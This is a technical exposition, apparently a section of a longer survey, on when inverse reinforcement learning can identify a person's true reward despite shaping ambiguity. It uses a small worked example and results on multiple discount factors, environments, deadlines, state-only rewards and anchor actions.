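| Version | "short" | "long" | "finish" | "back" | Sum of absolute rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped table | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | −5 | 13.5 |
| Original table | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
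| Optimal advantages | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | 1.18 |
| Lowest sum | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | −0.21 | 1.10 |

The logarithmic cost selects the same table. Counting zeros would not help either, because six tables in this family tie for the most, with two each. The result also depends on which steps the cost includes. If we minimized the cost only along the expert's path, the method could choose the optimal advantages, which would make the reward zero at every step of that path. Jenner and Gleave used expert runs for mountain car, though a potential with a limited form may not be able to make the reward zero at every step.

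A sparse or smooth version of a learned reward is therefore a convention for display. It would tell us something about the person only if people's rewards were sparse or smooth, which Jenner and Gleave do not claim. They recommend showing several versions, since each cost function describes one way a reward can be readable. Simplicity can also mislead when an observer has to learn both how people choose and what they want. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for the simplest joint explanation of the two always admits degenerate solutions.

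Jenner and Gleave say that the class of shaped rewards can be too large or too small. It can be too large because a learning algorithm may succeed with one version of a reward and fail with another, so an auditor who reads the simplified reward may not foresee what an agent trained on the original will do. It can be too small because an auditor who knows that some dynamics will never occur could safely simplify the reward further.

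### Is there a fact about the immediate reward?

One view is that only the class has meaning, so it is a mistake to ask which table in it is the true one. Ordinary utility theory supports this view. Two utility functions lead to the same choices between lotteries exactly when they differ by a positive scale and an added constant, and few people ask which constant is correct. Skalse and colleagues point out that shaping and scaling a reward make these same changes to the returns of trajectories. On this view, the potential is arbitrary, like the zero point of a temperature scale. The distance that Skalse and colleagues define between two rewards is accordingly zero whenever the rewards rank all policies alike.

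The opposing view is that a person has an immediate reward and that the goal is to find it. Knox and colleagues assume a hidden reward behind people's preferences, and they complain that mistaking advantages for rewards confuses practitioners' intuitions. Skalse and Abate likewise write mainly for observers who want to learn a person's true preferences rather than imitate that person. Skalse has written on both sides, which suggests that the choice of view depends partly on what the reward will be used for.

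The analogy with utility works as long as every choice is between complete trajectories from the same start in the same task. Suppose the demonstrator learns that the task will now end on arrival at B. If the rewards for individual steps stay the same, "long" is worth 0 under the original table and 4.5 under the shaped one, while "short" is worth 1 under both. With β = 1, the demonstrator would choose "long" with probability 0.269 under the original table and 0.971 under the shaped one. The tables therefore predict different behavior in a situation the observer has not seen, so the immediate reward has a meaning beyond the observed choices.

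Someone who believes only in the equivalence class can correctly reply that the new situation makes the class smaller, but this means the old class was too coarse to describe the person. The opposing view also has a difficulty, because people may not separate a reward from a forecast. Jenner and Gleave simulated feedback shaped by the optimal value because people tend to reward progress as well as success. A demonstrator may feel pleased on reaching B only because they expect to finish soon. If they are still pleased once they know they will have to stop there, B has some worth of its own; otherwise, the pleasure was a forecast.

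## What removes the ambiguity

The original and shaped tables predict different choices if the task ends on arrival in B, so observing that situation would show which table is right. An observer who cannot arrange it can gather other evidence, such as the choices of a less patient person or of the same person in another building. The observer can also make an assumption about the reward, for example that one action is worth nothing. This takes less work than gathering evidence, but a false assumption can fit every recorded choice.

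### A less patient demonstrator

A shaping term cancels only for an agent with the matching discount factor. Suppose a second person has the same rewards as the demonstrator in the small problem but a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.9. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the second person takes "long" with probability 0.450 under the original table and 0.909 under the shaped one. More generally, as long as finishing is the better choice in B, the log-odds of "long" over "short" for this person are

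−0.2 + 0.5Φ(B).

The factor 0.5 is the difference between the two discount factors. We can therefore work out Φ(B) from how often the second person takes "long", and then Φ(A) from how often they go "back" from B.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when observing a second demonstrator removes the ambiguity for entropy-seeking agents. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but one policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states. A second demonstrator has n unknown values of their own, but both demonstrators' values must lead to the same nk rewards, which gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. If enough of these equations are independent, either no reward fits both demonstrators or the reward is determined up to a constant. In the small problem, the known reward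 of zero after End fixes the constant too.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a simple form of the condition for the case where only the discount factor differs. A function of the next state must be constant if, in each state, its expected value is the same for every action. The small problem meets this condition, but a robot on a chessboard that moves to a square of the other color at every step does not. The robot spends every second step on white whatever it does, so a reward for standing on white squares never affects its choices, at any discount factor.

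The observer also has to know both discount factors. Cao and colleagues' characterization of the possible rewards holds for any discount factor, so an observer cannot infer from one person's choices how patient that person is. Suppose the second person's discount factor is really 0.5, which makes them indifferent between "long" and "short" under the original table. An observer who believes the factor is 0.4 sets −0.2 + 0.5Φ(B) to zero and concludes that Φ(B) is 0.4. The resulting table fits both people's choices perfectly.

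Comparing two people with nearly equal patience is a poor way to estimate the potential. If the second person's discount factor is 0.89, their log-odds of choosing "long" are 0.78 + 0.01Φ(B), so a small error in the measured frequency becomes a large error in the potential. Even with perfect knowledge of the first person, estimating Φ(B) with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 186,000 choices by the second, compared with about 65 if the second person's discount factor were 0.4. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations may have a unique solution but be so sensitive to errors that the solution is useless in practice.

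### People who do not discount exponentially

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Many people seem to put extra weight on the present. A simple model of this multiplies all future rewards by an additional factor, say one half, so that with γ = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. An agent like this may expect to discount exponentially from the next step on, but apply the extra factor again when that step arrives.

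Under the original table, this agent values "long" at 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 and "short" at 1. With β = 1, it takes "long" with probability 0.475. Under the shaped table, it values "long" at 4.5 + 0.45 × (−3) = 3.15, and the probability rises to 0.896. The potential now shows in the agent's behavior because the agent discounts the penalty for leaving B more heavily than the shaping formula does.

But the agent's present bias changes which rewards are indistinguishable without making the reward identifiable. There are four rewards and only two choice frequencies, so two numbers remain free. For example, rewards of 1 for "short", −0.45 for "long", 3 for "finish" and about 0.80 for "back" lead to the same choices as the original table, even though the two tables do not differ by a shaping term for γ = 0.9.

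An observer who overlooks the bias makes a worse mistake and rejects the true table along with all its shaped versions. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, these tables all predict "long" with probability 0.690, but the observer sees 0.475. With hyperbolic discounting, where the weight after t steps is 1/(1 + κt) for some positive κ, the ratio between successive weights changes with the delay, so no single γ makes the shaping terms cancel.

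### A second environment

A second environment can also reveal the potential. Suppose the demonstrator, with γ = 0.9, also works in a building where "long" leads back to A. If the reward has the form r(s,a), the original table makes "long" worth 0.9 and "short" worth 1, so the demonstrator takes "long" with probability 0.475. The shaped table gives a reward of 4.5 each time they take "long", so they would almost always take it.

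The potential becomes visible because the shaping term in r(s,a) contains the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)]

and stack the blocks for all actions. For entropy-seeking experts with the same reward, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

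The left half of the matrix generates all the shaping terms of one environment, and the right half generates those of the other. Each family has |S| dimensions. The rank is 2|S| minus the number of dimensions the families share, and they always share the constants. A rank of 2|S| − 1 therefore means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that behavior does not reveal in either environment.

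The test requires only the dynamics and the discount factors, not demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues applied it to 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair produced a matrix with the required rank of 35. They also used a grid with 100 squares, where a move went to a random neighboring square 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. In practice, researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and tiny errors can raise a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version of the test with a safety margin that grows with the estimation error.

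If the reward has the form R(s,a,s′), changing the dynamics cannot reveal the potential, because the shaping terms cancel along any route. In the building where "long" leads back to A, the demonstrator takes "long" with probability 0.475 under both tables. The theorem on two environments avoids this problem only under the assumption that an action has the same expected reward wherever it leads. This assumption is reasonable for the fuel an action uses, but not for the pleasure of arriving somewhere.

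A second environment can still expose successor redistribution in R(s,a,s′). For example, the rewards of −20 for reaching B and 80 for slipping would lead the demonstrator to avoid "long" once slips became rarer. A second discount factor exposes the potential in R(s,a,s′), which a second environment does not, but it cannot expose a redistribution because the expected reward of each action stays the same. To rule out both in an uncertain environment, an observer needs data from people with different patience and from environments with different dynamics.

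### What no number of environments can reveal

The reward for standing on white squares is an example of a broader problem. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable from any number of experts if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. The weather changes this way for a farmer, as do stock prices for a small investor. We can infer from a farmer's choices how much better it is to harvest on a dry day than on a wet one, but not whether the farmer enjoys dry days for their own sake, since nothing the farmer does brings more of them.

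This gap need not prevent transfer. If an observer knows which environment the robot will work in, the data are sufficient when every reward change that leaves behavior the same in all the observed environments also leaves it the same in the new one. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

They tested it in a windy grid with 400 states, in which the agent cannot influence the wind. The reward was never identifiable, but after observing four experts under different distributions of wind direction, they could train an agent that behaved optimally under a new distribution. Observing a fifth expert added nothing. They suspect the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

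Their other test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. Data from two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behavior when productivity was much more volatile. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly. This assumption also ruled out adding a constant to the reward, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state.

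### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition is either met or not, which is enough for an observer who knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show how this can fail with real data. The experts want to be in one of the states. In one environment, no action affects where they go next, while in the other, one action in one state has a very small effect.

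The two environments satisfy the rank condition however small the effect is. But suppose an observer reverses the sign of the reward, and so believes the experts want to be in the other state. Under this reversed reward, one expert is exactly optimal and the other is nearly optimal, so with a finite number of demonstrations the observer may not notice the error. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the reversed reward tends to leave it.

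Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are. They treat each environment's shaping terms as a flat surface in the space of all rewards. Two planes in ordinary space that pass through the same point share at least a line, and the angle between them determines how sharply they separate from that line. Principal angles extend this idea to more dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two environments' surfaces is always zero, because both contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

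Suppose each expert's behavior is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on that reward, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, then loses at most

ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ₂/2)),

where C depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The constant makes the guarantee very weak. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor

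|A|^(2+H) × exp(2RH/τ),

where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and both R and τ equal to 1, this factor alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight.

Their experiments give better evidence that the angle matters. They learned rewards from two experts on a windy grid, one facing north wind and the other east wind, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the angle. As the angle grew, the learned rewards came closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with south wind and one with no wind but with the actions swapped.

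Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to environments with similar dynamics, if the rewards are limited in size and a small loss is acceptable. Skalse and Abate's result has neither condition, which is why a change in a single state is enough to break the guarantee. In the small problem, a 1% chance of slipping was harmful only because we allowed a potential as large as 50. An observer with good reason to believe that the rewards are small can therefore tolerate small changes in the dynamics without collecting more evidence.

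### A deadline

A single person in a single environment can provide the missing evidence if the task has a deadline. With one step left, the person compares only immediate rewards because no later rewards follow. From their choices in state A of the small problem, the observer can then tell the two tables apart as clearly as from single-step comparisons judged by partial return, without depending on how a person understands a question.

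Choices made further from the deadline connect the rewards of different states. Cao and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the time-dependent policy of an entropy-seeking agent determines the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its start state and reach every other state within d moves, any deadline of d + 1 steps or more is enough. If the agent cannot stay in its start state, two loops through that state whose lengths have no common factor are also enough, but the deadline must be longer.

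The observer has to know what the person receives at the end and assume that the other rewards do not change as time runs out. Someone who starts to panic near a deadline would violate this assumption. The observer also needs many episodes, because the policy differs at each step and a single long recording no longer shows the same choice repeatedly.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with only one expert and no deadline needs an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends only on the current state. This assumption rules out most potentials, because a shaping term normally changes the rewards of different actions in the same state by different amounts.

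Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, uses this assumption to learn rewards that should still work when the dynamics change. The method trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. The classifier gives each step a score

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to become the reward and h to absorb the potential. It then estimates the probability that the step came from the expert as

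exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. Dividing by the policy's own probability matters because a common action is not necessarily a sign of the expert. The policy in turn learns to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the expert.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the classifier's best output is 0.5. The score must then equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action, which is the advantage for an entropy-seeking expert with β = 1. Kang points out that an observer could calculate this number directly from the expert's choices. The adversarial training therefore adds no information about the reward, and any further information has to come from the assumption about g.

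To see what the assumption achieves, let r be the true reward, V the expert's soft value function and d(s) the difference h(s) − V(s). In a deterministic environment, the true reward and the learned one must give the same advantage, so for every possible step

g(s) − r(s) = d(s) − γd(s′).

The left side does not depend on the action, so if two actions in s lead to different states, d must be equal in those two states. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, d is a constant and g is the true reward plus a constant.

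Kang lists four conditions for this argument and shows that it fails without any one of them.

The true reward must depend only on the state. In the small problem it does not, because "short" and "long" have different rewards in A. A state-only table still fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator perfectly, with −1.22 for either action in A and 0.89 for either action in B, so the observer would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes A. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if the value differences between actions satisfy a set of equations. With three or more actions in a state, the demonstrator's choices can therefore contradict the assumption. With two actions per state, as here, the equations have a solution and the observer would not notice the mistake. Letting g depend on the action would avoid the false assumption, but every potential would again be consistent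 with the behavior.

The environment must be deterministic. Otherwise the score depends on which next state occurs, but the advantage does not, so the two usually can't be equal at every step. Later methods replace h(s′) with its expected value, but Kang notes that this is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose one action always leads to a middle room, and the other leads to the left or the right room with equal probability. A potential of 1 in the left room, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right has the same expected value after either action, so the observer cannot detect it. Cao and colleagues show that state-only rewards can still be identifiable in stochastic environments, for example if each state has as many actions with truly different effects as it has possible next states.

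The next states must be connected by chains of shared predecessors. On the chessboard, every move leads to a square of the other color, so no chain links the two colors, and d can have one value on white squares and another on black ones. Cao and colleagues find that Fu, Luo and Levine did not state precisely what this condition requires of the actions. If there is only one action, all states may be linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so the observer learns nothing.

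Finally, training must continue until the policy matches the expert exactly and the classifier is as good as possible. If it stops earlier, the score reflects the state of the adversarial training between the policy and the classifier rather than the expert's advantages. Maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues showed that imitation alone is a poor check.

### Anchor actions

Econometricians often use doing nothing or leaving as the anchor action, and they usually set its reward to zero. An observer who knows this reward in every state can work out the rest of the reward function in three steps. Kang sets out these steps for entropy-seeking agents, and they also work for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the small problem.

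Suppose the observer correctly knows that "short" is worth 1 in A and "back" is worth 0 in B. The frequencies of the demonstrator's choices give the advantages of these two actions, −0.8 and −0.38. The observer next finds the values of the states from

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(S′)] − A(s,a₀),

where a₀ is the anchor action. This gives V(A) = 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8 and V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.38 = 2. The equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Finally, the value and advantage of each remaining action give its reward. "Long" is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and "finish" is worth 2, as in the original table.

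Suppose the observer treats "short" as giving up and sets its reward to zero. V(A) falls to 0.8 and V(B) to 1.10. The rewards become 0 for "short", −0.19 for "long", 1.10 for "finish" and 0 for "back". This table fits the demonstrator's choices perfectly, but a robot with a discount factor of 0.4 would take "long" for a return of 0.25, even though "short" is actually better. Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it can accommodate any preference between actions. That holds for the recorded choices, but the anchor becomes a factual claim, which can be false, once someone uses the reward with another discount factor or uses r(s,a) under other dynamics.

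Errors in the anchor's reward can also grow. If the anchor is "wait" and leaves the agent where it is, an error of 1 in its reward repeats at every future step in the equation for V, which changes the value by 10 when γ = 0.9. In a task that never ends, an error that is the same in every state is harmless because it only adds a constant to every reward. The error is harmful if it varies between states, for example because waiting is more unpleasant in some than in others.

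An anchor must also be common enough for the observer to estimate how often people choose it. Some problems have no obvious anchor, especially when actions are continuous. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the idea by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of a single action. A classifier estimates the policy from the recorded choices, and standard regression methods then solve an equation much like the one above. In experiments, this recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural method based on a single anchor, which did poorly when the anchor was rare or there were many actions.

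The observer can set the average by convention or measure it. If the observer gives all actions equal weight and sets the average to zero in every state, the result in the small problem is the table of advantages for the random policy. This table is useful only for comparing rewards. A hospital may have separate records of how patients in each condition fared on average under the usual treatments. If those outcomes measure the reward, they give the average for each state, and the doctors' choices give the differences between treatments. In the small problem, the corresponding averages are 0.31 in A and 1.19 in B, and only the original table matches both these averages and the choices.

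### Simple rewards and well-chosen tests

Observers sometimes know more about a reward's structure than about its values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a deadline in which the reward may change over time, which adds ambiguity because the potential can differ at every step. They consider two kinds of simple reward, one that switches as rarely as possible and one built from as few features as possible, where the features themselves are unknown.

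To find the fewest reward switches, Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards. It looks for the longest final period that a single unchanging reward can explain, then does the same for the period before it, and so on. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number in a reasonable computing time. Finding the fewest features is harder, and they use an approximation for it.

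Neither kind of simplicity guarantees a unique answer. If the robot on the chessboard has an unchanging reward, a permanent bonus for white squares adds no switches. It adds no features either, because a feature can be any function of state and action. A person's wishes may also change more often than they do in the simplest explanation.

Knowing where rewards can occur is more useful than a general preference for simplicity. If the observer knows that only steps into End earn a reward, then "long" and "back" must be worth zero, and the original table is the only one that fits. Each assumption in the following table perfectly fits the choices of the demonstrator, who has γ = 0.9, but each makes a different prediction about a person with γ = 0.4.

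| Assumption | "short" | "long" | "finish" | "back" | Probability of "long" at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only steps into End earn a reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.450 |
| "Short" and "back" are worth zero | 0 | −0.19 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.562 |
| The reward depends only on the state | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.588 |
| The two rewards in each state average zero | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.638 |

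A few hundred choices by a less patient person would therefore be enough to tell the top row from the other three. The observer can use an assumption to get a provisional reward, then test it in situations where other candidate rewards predict different choices.

Letting the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates also reduces the ambiguity. Amin and Singh studied this in work from 2016 and 2017 that Cao and colleagues discuss. With suitable environments, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. The scale stays unknown because the expert in that work makes no random mistakes. A researcher who knows the dynamics can also calculate the principal angles between possible environments and pick a pair that differs strongly before collecting any demonstrations.

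In the small problem, a person with discount factor γ′ chooses "long" over "short" with log-odds 2γ′ − 1 + (0.9 − γ′)Φ(B), provided that finishing is still the better choice in B. The potential affects these log-odds most when γ′ is zero, which means the person cares only about the next step. Few people are that impatient, but ending the task on arrival in B gives the same log-odds, −1 + 0.9Φ(B), however patient the person is.
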